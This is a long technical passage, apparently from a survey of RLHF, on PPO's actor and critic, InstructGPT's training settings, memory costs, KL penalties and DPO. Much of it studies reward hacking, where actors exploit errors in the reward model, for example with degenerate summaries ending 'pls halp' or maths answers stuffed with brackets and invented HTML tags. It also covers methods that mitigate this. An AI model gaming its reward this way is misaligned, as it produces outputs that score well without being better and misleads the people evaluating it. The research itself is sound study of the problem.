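**Actor update.** PPO raises the log-probability of each token in proportion to its advantage. The ratio of a token's probability under the current actor to its probability under the old policy starts at 1. Suppose that after a few updates on this batch, the probability of "Canberra" has risen from 37% to 48%, a ratio of 1.3. The clipping limit is 1.2, so PPO takes the smaller of 1.3 × 0.44 = 0.57 and 1.2 × 0.44 = 0.53. That value stays at 0.53 however likely the token becomes, so its term in the objective no longer raises its probability. The token's KL penalty is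 still −0.05, because the software computed it before the update. If the actor writes the same response in the next batch, the penalty will be −0.076.

**Critic update.** The critic trains to reduce the squared difference between its predictions (0.6, 0.5 and 0.8) and the targets (0.90, 0.94 and 1.00). All three predictions were too low, so this response raises them. If later responses to the same prompt do worse, they will lower the predictions again.

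A real batch contains hundreds of responses, and the updates combine their effects. The software then discards the batch and samples a new one from the updated actor.

The six tasks place different demands on hardware. The actor needs 500 sequential passes to generate a 500-token response, because each token depends on the ones before it. The other three models process the finished response, so each can handle all 500 tokens in one pass, and the three passes can run at the same time. He et al. describe generation as limited by memory and training as limited by computation.

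### Why the reward model cannot act as the critic

In the example, the reward model and the critic both output a number for text about Canberra, and the critic probably started as a copy of the reward model. Using the reward model for both jobs would fail for three reasons, although it would avoid training a large network and save most of the memory that network needs.

The reward model was trained only on comparisons of finished responses. It can output a number for the fragment "It's", but its training doesn't make that number a prediction of how the response will end. It might well score the fragment −2, as it would a terrible answer. If that score replaced the critic's prediction of 0.5, the advantage of "Canberra" would be 2.94 instead of 0.44. The actor would get almost seven times as much credit for the word, mostly because the text before it was incomplete.

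The reward model is also frozen, so its output for a given unfinished response would stay the same during training. The correct forecast of the final reward rises as the actor gets better at finishing that response.

The third problem is that the reward model's score leaves out the KL penalties still to come. The return from the start of the example is 0.93, not 1.0, because the penalties total 0.07. In longer responses this gap can be large. Stiennon and colleagues' final 1.3-billion-parameter actor was 18 nats from its reference with β at 0.05, so the penalties averaged 0.9 points per summary, which is substantial on a scale where the average human-written summary scores 0. A critic has to predict these penalties, which depend on both the actor and the reference.

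The reward model is still a good starting point for the critic. It has already learned to score finished responses, and making a prediction near the end of a response is a similar task. Training then has to teach the critic to make predictions from earlier points in the response, account for the penalties and adjust as the actor changes.

### InstructGPT's PPO stage

Ouyang and colleagues applied this design to a much wider range of tasks. For actors of every size up to 175 billion parameters, they used one 6-billion-parameter reward model and a critic initialized from it. They also tried 175-billion-parameter reward models, which could predict preferences somewhat better. But training was less stable, which made them less suitable as a starting point for the critic, and using them would have greatly increased the compute PPO required. In preliminary tests, the 6-billion-parameter models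 produced equally strong actors.

Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, recommend a reward model larger than the actor. They compare it to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, where one network produces samples and a second learns to tell them from real data. The comparison is loose, since InstructGPT's reward model was not trained against the actor during PPO. That reward model was also about one twenty-ninth the size of InstructGPT's largest actor, which makes InstructGPT a strong counterexample to their recommendation.

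The PPO stage was short by the standards of language-model training. Each actor generated 256,000 responses to about 31,000 different prompts, or roughly eight per prompt. The researchers divided the responses into 500 batches of 512 and split each batch into eight minibatches of 64. They went through each batch once, making about 4,000 updates in total. Stiennon and colleagues had used a million responses and gone through each batch four times.

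The KL coefficient was 0.02, the clipping limit was 0.2, and future rewards were not discounted. The actor's updates started at a tenth of their full size and grew over the first ten batches. The researchers also kept a running average of the actor's weights, which smooths fluctuations between updates.

Labelers preferred InstructGPT's responses to those of its supervised starting point, the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, 73% of the time. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good responses. They preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3. Labelers who had supplied none of the training data had similar preferences.

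On tasks where the response should use only information from the prompt, such as summarization, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The comparison with the SFT model is the most relevant one here because it isolates the combined effect of the last two stages, reward modeling and PPO. It cannot show how much the critic or the reference model contributed.

### The pretraining term

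PPO also made the actor worse at some tasks. Ouyang and colleagues tested it on public benchmarks, including SQuAD and DROP, where the model answers questions about a passage, and HellaSwag, where it picks the most plausible continuation of a text. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included worked examples.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining term |
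|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column is the version that the paper calls InstructGPT by default. Its training adds a term to the objective that rewards the actor for predicting ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data:

objective = E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ) ] + c × E[ log π(z) ]

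The first average is over prompts x and the actor's responses y, as before. The second is over passages z from the pretraining data, and the researchers set its weight, c, to 27.8. For every minibatch, the software adds the gradient from PPO to the gradient from the pretraining text before updating the actor. Training used eight pretraining examples for every response.

Because the reference model is meant to keep the actor close to where it started, the researchers tried to prevent the losses by raising the KL coefficient instead of adding the new term. They used the 1.3-billion-parameter actor and measured the divergence from the original GPT-3, not from the SFT model. Even a coefficient of 2.0, 100 times the usual value, did not fully restore performance on DROP and SQuAD, and the reward fell sharply. A pretraining coefficient of 20 or more reversed the losses at that size.

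A likely reason is that the two terms cover different text. The KL penalty compares the actor and the reference only on the actor's responses to the training prompts. Those prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and few resembled DROP. Weight changes that hardly affect these responses can still affect other tasks, and the penalty doesn't measure those effects. The pretraining term trains the actor directly on a broad range of text.

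Labelers liked the two versions about equally, but the one trained with the pretraining term was less truthful. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the smallest PPO actor gave truthful answers 55% of the time without the term and 30% with it, about the same as the original GPT-3. At 175 billion parameters the difference was much smaller, 76% without the term and 71% with it. Training on internet text may bring back some of the errors in that text along with useful skills.

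### The memory cost of four models

Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, call the need to hold all four models in memory the "four-model bottleneck". They note that above 7 billion parameters, it often forces teams to split the models across several processors. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *RPEG*, count 16 bytes per parameter for a model in training and 2 for a frozen one. If all four models are the same size and stay fully loaded, the two in training and the two frozen ones together take 36 bytes for each parameter in one model.

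| Model | Bytes per parameter | Memory for 7 billion parameters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | 16 | 112 GB | 44% |
| Critic | 16 | 112 GB | 44% |
| Reference model | 2 | 14 GB | 6% |
| Reward model | 2 | 14 GB | 6% |
| Total | 36 | 252 GB | 100% |

The 2 bytes hold the weight at 16-bit precision. In a model being trained, the gradient takes another 2 bytes. The remaining 12 hold a more precise copy of the weight, so that rounding doesn't erase small updates, and two running averages that the optimizer uses to set the size of each step.

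Even at this modest size, the models' 252 GB would take four graphics processors with 80 GB each, before counting the intermediate results that training also has to store. Dropping a full-size critic would save eight times as much memory as dropping the reference model. Dropping a critic as small as InstructGPT's would save much less. By the same accounting, InstructGPT's 175-billion-parameter actor needed about 2,800 GB, while its 6-billion-parameter critic needed 96 GB, or 3% of the total.

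Adapters, the small sets of add-on weights that Santacroce and colleagues used, reduce training memory more generally. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes a large weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. Only the thin matrices need gradients and optimizer memory. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million weights, two thin matrices of rank 128 (4,096 × 128 and 128 × 4,096) have 1.05 million in total, a sixteenth as many.

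Adapters also let several models share one set of frozen weights. Santacroce and colleagues found that switching the adapters off to recover the reference and reward models, instead of storing them separately, saved about 20% of memory without hurting performance. Kutalev and Markoff kept one SFT model in memory as the reference and added a separate adapter for each of the other three models. They used this design with models of 7 and 29 billion parameters.

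Santacroce and colleagues got their largest savings by putting all four models on one base network. Four separate 7-billion-parameter models, with adapters for the two being trained, used 68 GB per processor to handle one response at a time. The shared design handled four at a time in 71 GB and cut the processing time per response from 18.8 seconds to 6.5. They estimated that training all the weights would take 220 GB but did not run it because of the expense, so their results do not show whether adapters reduce quality compared with full training.

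The effect of sharing on quality depended on the model. With Llama at 7 billion parameters, the shared design had a higher average win rate than separate models with adapters, 55.5% against 50.7%. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the separate models did better, 56.6% against 52.3%. The researchers suggest that a small network may lack the capacity to be both a language model and a reward model.

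### Settings that decide whether a run works

Two teams can use the same four models and formulas and get very different results. Santacroce and colleagues call PPO's performance highly inconsistent and attribute this partly to differences in implementation. Many of the implementation details that affect results concern the critic and the advantages computed from it.

The critic's predictions can be very poor at first. A useful check is explained variance, which compares the critic's errors with the natural variation in returns:

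explained variance = 1 − variance(return − prediction) / variance(return)

A perfect critic scores 1, and one that always predicts the same number scores 0. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a verifiable reward. Their critic's score started at −32, meaning that the variance of its errors was 33 times that of the returns, and rose to about 0.55 after 800 steps. While the score is below 0, subtracting the critic's predictions adds more noise than it removes.

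Starting the critic from the reward model helps with this problem. Some teams also train the critic alone for a short warm-up, such as 20 steps, before the actor's first update. The actor doesn't change during the warm-up, so the critic has a fixed target to learn. Later researchers pretrained the critic for much longer.

After that, the critic has to keep up as the actor changes. Recent runs commonly set its learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to ten times the actor's. Li and colleagues used this ratio, as did *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) and the RLHF run in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026). This agrees with Konda and Tsitsiklis's older result that the critic should learn faster than the actor changes.

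The critic can also change too quickly. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* clips the critic's predictions, much as PPO clips the actor's ratios. With the paper's limit of 0.2, training on this batch would push the prediction of 0.5 before "Canberra" toward its target of 0.94, but stop pushing at 0.7. The paper's training run also normalized the rewards and limited them to between −10 and 10, so that one extreme score could not dominate a batch.

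Rescaling matters because the average and spread of the scores shift during training. Kutalev and Markoff first normalized the scores with a moving average and standard deviation, but training often diverged suddenly. Normalizing the advantages within each batch, by subtracting the batch's mean advantage and dividing by the standard deviation, worked much better. If the three-token response were the whole batch, its advantages of 0.30, 0.44 and 0.20 would become −0.15, 1.29 and −1.14. A real batch has thousands of tokens, so a good response would usually keep its positive advantages.

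If all three advantages were a hundredth as large, their normalized values would be the same. So late in training, when the actor has little left to learn and the advantages are mostly noise, normalization enlarges that noise to the size of a real signal. Kutalev and Markoff saw their actor gradually deteriorate at this stage. They recommend stopping early or reducing the learning rate once the score has risen substantially.

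Training is also sensitive to the number of updates per batch. In Li and colleagues' early runs, with 2 to 16 updates per batch, the actor's choices of tokens became either almost deterministic or increasingly random. One update per batch, using all the responses at once, kept training stable for hundreds of steps. They concluded that large, noisy updates had caused the instability that others blamed on the critic. With a single update, every probability ratio is still 1 when PPO computes the gradient, so clipping has no effect. InstructGPT used eight updates per batch, and Stiennon and colleagues made four passes through each batch. Both worked, but their responses were far shorter than the thousands of tokens in Li and colleagues' runs.

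Stiennon and colleagues found that storing weights at 32-bit precision improved PPO's results, and they used it for all their runs.

The KL coefficient has varied more than most settings. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05, InstructGPT used 0.02, *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* used 0.001, and Li and colleagues used no penalty. Reward models score on different scales, so a team cannot just copy a value from another paper. During PPO, Kutalev and Markoff tracked the score and watched for drops in the actor's benchmark results in mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

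## How far the KL penalty prevents reward hacking, 2020 to 2026

Two textbooks, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), present the KL penalty as a safeguard against reward hacking, in which the actor scores highly by exploiting errors in the reward rather than by giving better responses. Ziegler and colleagues' actors produced gibberish when trained without the penalty, so the danger is real, but that result doesn't measure how much protection a penalty of a given strength provides. Researchers have since measured that protection and found it weaker than the textbooks suggest.

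### People's judgments of overtrained actors

Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of actors with different values of β against an earlier version of their reward model, then asked labelers to compare the actors' summaries with human-written ones. Small changes in β made a large difference to how far an actor moved. These are three of the actors they trained against that reward model:

| β | KL from the reference (nats) |
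|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.8 |
| 0.07 | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | 19.0 |

Halving the KL coefficient β multiplied the actor's distance from the reference model by five. With light training, labelers liked the summaries better than before. With more training, labelers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually they tended to prefer summaries with lower scores. Training past the point where a higher score means a better response is called overoptimization.

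The paper includes summaries from an actor whose KL divergence from the reference model had reached 250 nats. One reads, in part, "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Summaries of posts about gymnastics and about a password left saved on a work computer use much the same wording, and many of the summaries end with "pls halp". They still convey the rough gist of each post, unlike the gibberish that Ziegler and colleagues reported.

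A separate test suggests that the pleas for help may have come from the reward model. The researchers added "What should I do?" to human-written summaries from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the altered version higher 66% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter one did so only about 25% of the time.

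### A formula for overoptimization

Tracing the whole rise and fall takes far more human judgments than a team can afford, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model was InstructGPT's reward model, with 6 billion parameters. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then used PPO to train an actor, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, to raise a proxy's score, and used the gold model to measure whether the responses were actually improving. Only one set of runs used a KL penalty.

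The gold score rose and then fell, and a simple formula fit the curve well:

gold score = d × (a − b ln d), where d = √KL

The KL divergence is between the actor and its starting point. The number a sets how quickly the gold score rises, and b sets how strongly overoptimization pulls it back down (b has nothing to do with the penalty coefficient β). With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the curve looks like this:

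| KL (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 60 | 7.7 | 1.40 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.01 |
| 200 | 14.1 | −0.84 |

The gain peaks at a KL of 20 nats. By 148 nats it is gone, and after that the actor is worse than when it started. For any positive a and b, the formula predicts that the gain reaches zero at e² (about 7.4) times the KL at the peak. The formula can't be exact near the start of training, because its slope is infinite at zero KL.

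Larger proxy reward models had about the same a but a smaller b. In the example, reducing b to 0.3 would move the peak from 20 to 106 nats and raise its height from 1.8 to 3.1. A better reward model therefore allows more training and makes that training more useful.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxy reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, while using 8,000 different comparisons worked much better.

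In a comparison of only two actor sizes, size made little difference to reward hacking. The 6-billion-parameter actor started with a higher gold score and gained less from training than the 1.2-billion-parameter actor. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

Gao and colleagues also studied best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the unchanged actor and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The gold score followed a slightly different formula, d × (a − b d). They chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

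One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small proxy, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Single questions don't follow the average curve closely, though. The best of 30,000 was an answer about potholes, which had a higher gold score than "A sponge".

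Best-of-n sampling peaked at a far smaller KL than PPO did. Stiennon and colleagues had noticed that, at the same average reward, human judges found the two methods' summaries similar in quality, even though PPO's actor was further from the reference. KL therefore does not measure how much hacking has occurred. Gao and colleagues point out that an actor can change in ways that add to the KL without affecting the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behavior a great deal.

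### The penalty as a way of stopping early

In the remaining runs, Gao and colleagues varied the KL coefficient, using an actor and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL from the starting point, the gold score was the same for every coefficient. A stronger penalty only made the actor settle at a smaller KL. The researchers concluded that the penalty affected the gold score in the same way as stopping an unpenalized run early.

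The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given KL, so it widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. This fits the formula for the best possible actor, whose proxy score is the highest attainable at its distance from the reference. The only reward in the formula is the proxy, so the additional points can come from the proxy's errors as easily as from better responses. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" for this reason. The penalty limits the damage by restricting how far the actor can move, but it doesn't correct the proxy's errors.

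Stopping early still helps a lot. In the made-up example, a run that stops in time gets the best score on the curve, while one that continues ends up below zero. But a team can't learn from the penalty where to stop. Setting β too low allows overoptimization, and setting it too high gives up improvements that the reward model could have delivered. A real run has no gold model, so people have to read the responses.

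Gao and colleagues caution that their result on the penalty could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters such as the learning rate, and they mostly used PPO's default settings. Their gold model also came from the same GPT-3 family as the proxies, so the two may share errors that people would have noticed. PPO's clipping, which slows the actor's drift from its starting point, was active throughout. It seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty did, but the researchers did not know why.

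### Which errors the penalty can contain

The effect of a KL penalty depends on the kind of errors the reward model makes. Suppose a proxy score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that expected true quality then rises steadily with the proxy score. If the two variances are equal, it rises half as much as the proxy score does. Such errors make training less effective but can't make the gold score fall, so the decline must come from errors of another kind.

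The reward model may learn a pattern that holds in its training data but not elsewhere. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, it may keep rewarding length after it stops being useful. Keeping the actor near the reference helps with this kind of error, because the pattern is more likely to hold there.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the penalty cannot contain heavy-tailed errors, where the probability of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. The penalty fails because very large errors, though rare, are still too frequent.

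Suppose the reference writes a worthless response once in t³ tries, and the reward model overrates it by t points. An actor that copies the reference, except that it writes this response once in t tries, gains about one point of average reward. The table shows the KL for several values of t. For comparison, the last column uses a light-tailed error, where the reference writes the response with probability e^−t.

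| Size of error, t | How often the actor writes it | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.99 |

With the heavy tail, gaining the same extra point requires less and less KL as the error grows. At β = 0.1, the penalty in the last row is about 0.001 points, so the actor keeps almost the whole gain. If the actor instead wrote the response 1% of the time, it would gain ten points and add 0.15 nats of KL. With the light tail, the KL required for the extra point approaches 1 nat, so it never becomes negligible.

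Kwa and colleagues prove the general version. If the reward under the reference is heavy-tailed, there are actors with arbitrarily high average reward and a KL arbitrarily close to zero. Such an actor scores far higher without writing better responses, though this does not make it dangerous in itself, since nearly all its responses are the same as the reference's. The theorem shows only that such actors exist, and PPO may not find one. PPO learns from the responses the actor writes, and an actor that starts from the reference in the last row would write the response once in a billion tries.

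They also prove that if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the best actor's true quality rise without limit. In that case, the penalty isn't needed to prevent hacking.

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores on random tokens and on text from a chatbot mostly looked light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences to which the larger model gave too high a score. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chatbot's ordinary text, but the chatbot was extremely unlikely to write it. An actor that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chatbot, and its average score would rise by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction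 of possible sequences, so it cannot rule out worse ones.

Overoptimization occurred in Gao and colleagues' experiments, which should not have happened if the errors were both light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think it occurred because the errors depended on quality. In their example, quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Responses within one standard deviation of the average get random errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others are scored exactly. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet a response that scores 6 or more is over 100,000 times as likely to be a mediocre one with a large positive error as an excellent one. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore returns the average quality to where it began.

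Limiting the reward to a fixed range rules out heavy tails, and some PPO runs do this to keep training stable. It does not remove reward errors that depend on the response's quality. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

### Resetting the reference and looking for flat optima

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the actor where the reward is accurate, even if that is far from where it started. They used a variant of GRPO, which has no critic, so their results concern the reference and the reward, not PPO as a whole.

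Ackermann and colleagues took their first method, reference resets, from a 2025 paper by other researchers. It keeps the KL penalty but replaces the reference with a copy of the current actor at regular intervals. Over successive resets, the actor can move any distance from the original reference. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, with a public 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. The table shows how often the gold model scored an actor's summary above the human-written one.

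| | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| Reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Resetting the reference model improved results by 8 to 16 points in three cases and made almost no difference in the fourth. The smallest Pythia model trained with resets did better than a Pythia model almost three times its size trained with a fixed reference.

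In theory, resets should have the same effect as a weaker penalty. The best actor in the first stage multiplies each reference probability by e^(r/β), up to a constant. The best actor in the second stage multiplies the result by e^(r/β) again, for a total of e^(2r/β), and a single stage with half the β would give the same actor. But when Ackermann and colleagues tried a range of weaker penalties with Pythia 1B, none matched the resets, so the benefit must come from how training proceeds rather than from a different optimal actor.

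Their explanation is based on the size of the gradient. In each stage, the reward rose quickly and then leveled off. As training continued after that, the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the actor's current responses. A small gradient suggests a flat optimum, where slightly changing the actor hardly changes its score. Exploits, such as odd formatting that confuses the reward model, tend to be sharp peaks in the score. True quality should change more smoothly, so a sharp peak is probably an error.

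The second method, gradient regularization, aims for flat optima directly. It drops the reference model and subtracts a multiple of the gradient's squared length from the average reward J:

objective = J − γ ‖∇J‖²

Differentiating the second term exactly would take a lot of computation. The software instead computes the gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it, computes the gradient again, and uses the difference between the two gradients. In one set of experiments, this lengthened the actor's update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the responses.

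Ackermann and colleagues compared the methods on general instructions, using Qwen2.5 models and preferences from GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. GPT-4.1 nano also judged how often the final responses beat a set of reference responses.

| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
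| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularization did best at every size. The second and third rows conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that the KL penalty acts like early stopping. Every run in the table was stopped early, based on its win rate during training, so a penalty that worked only as early stopping should have added little, but it added 4 to 9 points. The comparison may favor the penalty, because the researchers tried several penalty strengths and reported the best, while the runs without regularization had no such setting to tune. They also used a different algorithm, models and judge from Gao and colleagues.

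The same paper shows how much depends on the reward. The researchers trained models on grade-school mathematics problems with two different rewards. One was a fixed rule that checked the answer and its format. The other kept the format check but used a small language model, which could see the correct answer, to score the answer. The table gives accuracy on new problems.

| | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
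|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The judge was easy to exploit. Without regularization, the actors learned to fill their answers with brackets and invented HTML tags, and the larger actor lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems. The KL penalty prevented that collapse. The rule was much harder to exploit, and with it the penalty lowered the smaller actor's accuracy by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger one's.

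If a reward model overrates a broad class of responses, such as all long ones, the resulting optimum could be flat but wrong, and gradient regularization might lead the actor toward it. Ackermann and colleagues warn of this risk but did not see it happen. Their mathematical argument also assumes continuous actions, while a language model chooses among separate tokens.

### When a stronger penalty lowers accuracy

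A KL penalty can also preserve errors the reference already makes. Li, Pandey and Chen showed this in *Wrong the Same Way* (November 2026), using verifiable rewards and no learned reward model. Their actor was a network with about 100,000 parameters that learned 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, a flawed checker accepted the correct answer and one designated wrong answer. Because only 100 answers were possible, the researchers could compute every probability exactly instead of estimating it from samples.

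Before this training, the network gave the correct answer 44% of the time, and about 13% of the probability it assigned to accepted answers was on wrong ones. In a setting where each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, training without a KL penalty raised accuracy to 97.8%, while training with a KL penalty of β = 0.3 raised it to only 82.1%.

The formula for the best actor explains much of the lost accuracy. The checker gives the correct answer and the accepted wrong answer the same reward, so the penalty keeps the odds between them the same as in the reference model. If 13% of accepted answers stay wrong, accuracy cannot exceed about 87%, however long training lasts. Without the penalty, the network did better because it used the same weights for all 64 problems. An answer that the checker wrongly accepted on one problem was usually rejected on the others, and learning to avoid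 it on those problems made it less likely on all of them.

Sharing weights can also have the opposite effect. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, none provided training against it. With the learning rate tripled, the wrong share of accepted answers rose by an average of 60 percentage points. A pull back toward the reference would help there, because the reference had a better mix of answers. Li, Pandey and Chen therefore argue that a KL penalty helps only if the reference's mix is better than the one training would reach without the penalty. They planted the errors in a very small model, so the results are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a chatbot.

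### Improving the reward instead

Since the penalty doesn't correct the reward model's errors, other researchers have tried to reduce the errors or make them harder to exploit. One approach is to train several reward models and trust a high score only if all of them give one. Suppose three models score an ordinary response 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and a piece of gibberish 5, 0.5 and −1. The gibberish has the higher average, 1.5 against 1.0, but its lowest score is −1 against 0.9. An actor trained on the lowest score gets a high reward only when all three models score its response highly. Another option is to train the actor on the average score minus a multiple of the variance among the scores.

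*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested such conservative combinations in a setup like Gao and colleagues'. They eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n sampling and improved performance by up to 70%. However, an ensemble protects only against errors that its members don't share. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) cites earlier work in which ensembles were more effective when each member was pretrained separately, which takes far more compute than fine-tuning one pretrained model several times. To save memory, the paper instead uses one shared network with several output layers and takes the lowest score.

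Merging reduces the compute needed to run the reward model, but gives up the separate scores. Fu and Xue gave a reward model eight parallel copies of some of its layers, trained them so that they could specialize, and averaged the copies into a single network of the original size. They tested it with PPO on a 1.1-billion-parameter model, using a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. With an ordinary reward model, the gold score rose early and then collapsed while the proxy score kept climbing, even though the runs included a KL penalty with β at 0.01.

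The gold score peaked higher with the merged reward model than with the ordinary one. It then declined too, but stayed well above the ordinary model's. The versions that used four or six specialized copies per token during reward training generally did better than ensembles of four separate reward models. Fu and Xue trained the gold model on the same human preferences as the proxies, so the gold score would not reveal any error that came from the labels.

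Fresh labels correct errors that the actor has already found. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose a team divides a run into k equal stages and trains a new reward model for each one. If a and b stay the same and the distances d add up, the final gold score is

d × (a − b ln d + b ln k)

In the earlier example, using one reward model up to 148 nats gave no improvement. Replacing it once, when d reached half its final value, would give a gold score of about 3.4, nearly twice the highest score the single model could reach at any distance. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they expect it to fail if the stages become too short.

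Stiennon and colleagues had already used such labels when they retrained their reward model between rounds. About an eighth of the comparisons used to train their final reward models were of summaries from actors that had moved 9.4 and 19 nats from the reference model when trained against the earlier reward model.

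## Training without a reward model or a reference model, 2023 to 2026

Ensembles and fresh labels improve the reward model, but a team still has to train one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Stanford University, presented a way to train the actor directly on human comparisons. The method is now usually called DPO.

### How DPO turns comparisons into an actor

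DPO starts from the formula for the best possible actor under a KL penalty, which gives the best actor π\* for any reward r. Solving it for r gives the reward for which a particular actor would be the best one:

r(y) = β log( π\*(y) / ρ(y) ) + β log Z

Here ρ is the reference model, and Z is the sum over all possible responses, which nobody can compute for a real language model. But the Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the β log Z in both of them cancels. With the actor in training, π, in place of π\*, the loss for one comparison is

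loss = −log σ( β log( π(chosen) / ρ(chosen) ) − β log( π(rejected) / ρ(rejected) ) )

This is the reward model's loss, with the score replaced by β times the log-ratio of actor to reference, called the implicit reward. Minimizing the loss fits the implicit reward to people's choices and so trains the actor directly.

Suppose β is 0.1, and the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38. The table shows the actor at the start of training and after two possible training outcomes.

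| | Log-probability of chosen | Log-probability of rejected | Implicit reward of chosen | Implicit reward of rejected | Gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −40 | −38 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Outcome 1 | −38 | −43 | +0.2 | −0.5 | 0.7 | 0.40 |
| Outcome 2 | −45 | −50 | −0.5 | −1.2 | 0.7 | 0.40 |

At the start, the actor is over seven times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one, but both implicit rewards are zero because the actor is still identical to the reference. Training then raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's, weighting each pair by β × (1 − σ(gap)). This weight falls from 0.05 at the start to 0.033 once the gap between the two rewards reaches 0.7, so pairs that the actor already orders correctly have less influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

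The second outcome has the same loss as the first, although both responses have become less likely. Their lost probability has gone to other responses, and the loss does not depend on which ones.

β has the same role as in the KL penalty. If 69% of people prefer the chosen response, the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.8. At β = 0.1, the actor reaches that gap by changing the odds between the two responses by a factor of e^8, or about 3,000. At β = 0.5, a factor of 5 is enough. Lambert describes this trade-off as static, because β alone sets it.

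The actor generates no new responses during DPO training, so a reward model has nothing to score and a critic has no returns to predict. DPO still needs the reference model because the loss uses its log-probability for both responses in each pair. The pairs and the reference model are fixed, so software can compute these log-probabilities once and then remove the reference model from memory.

### Comparisons of DPO and PPO

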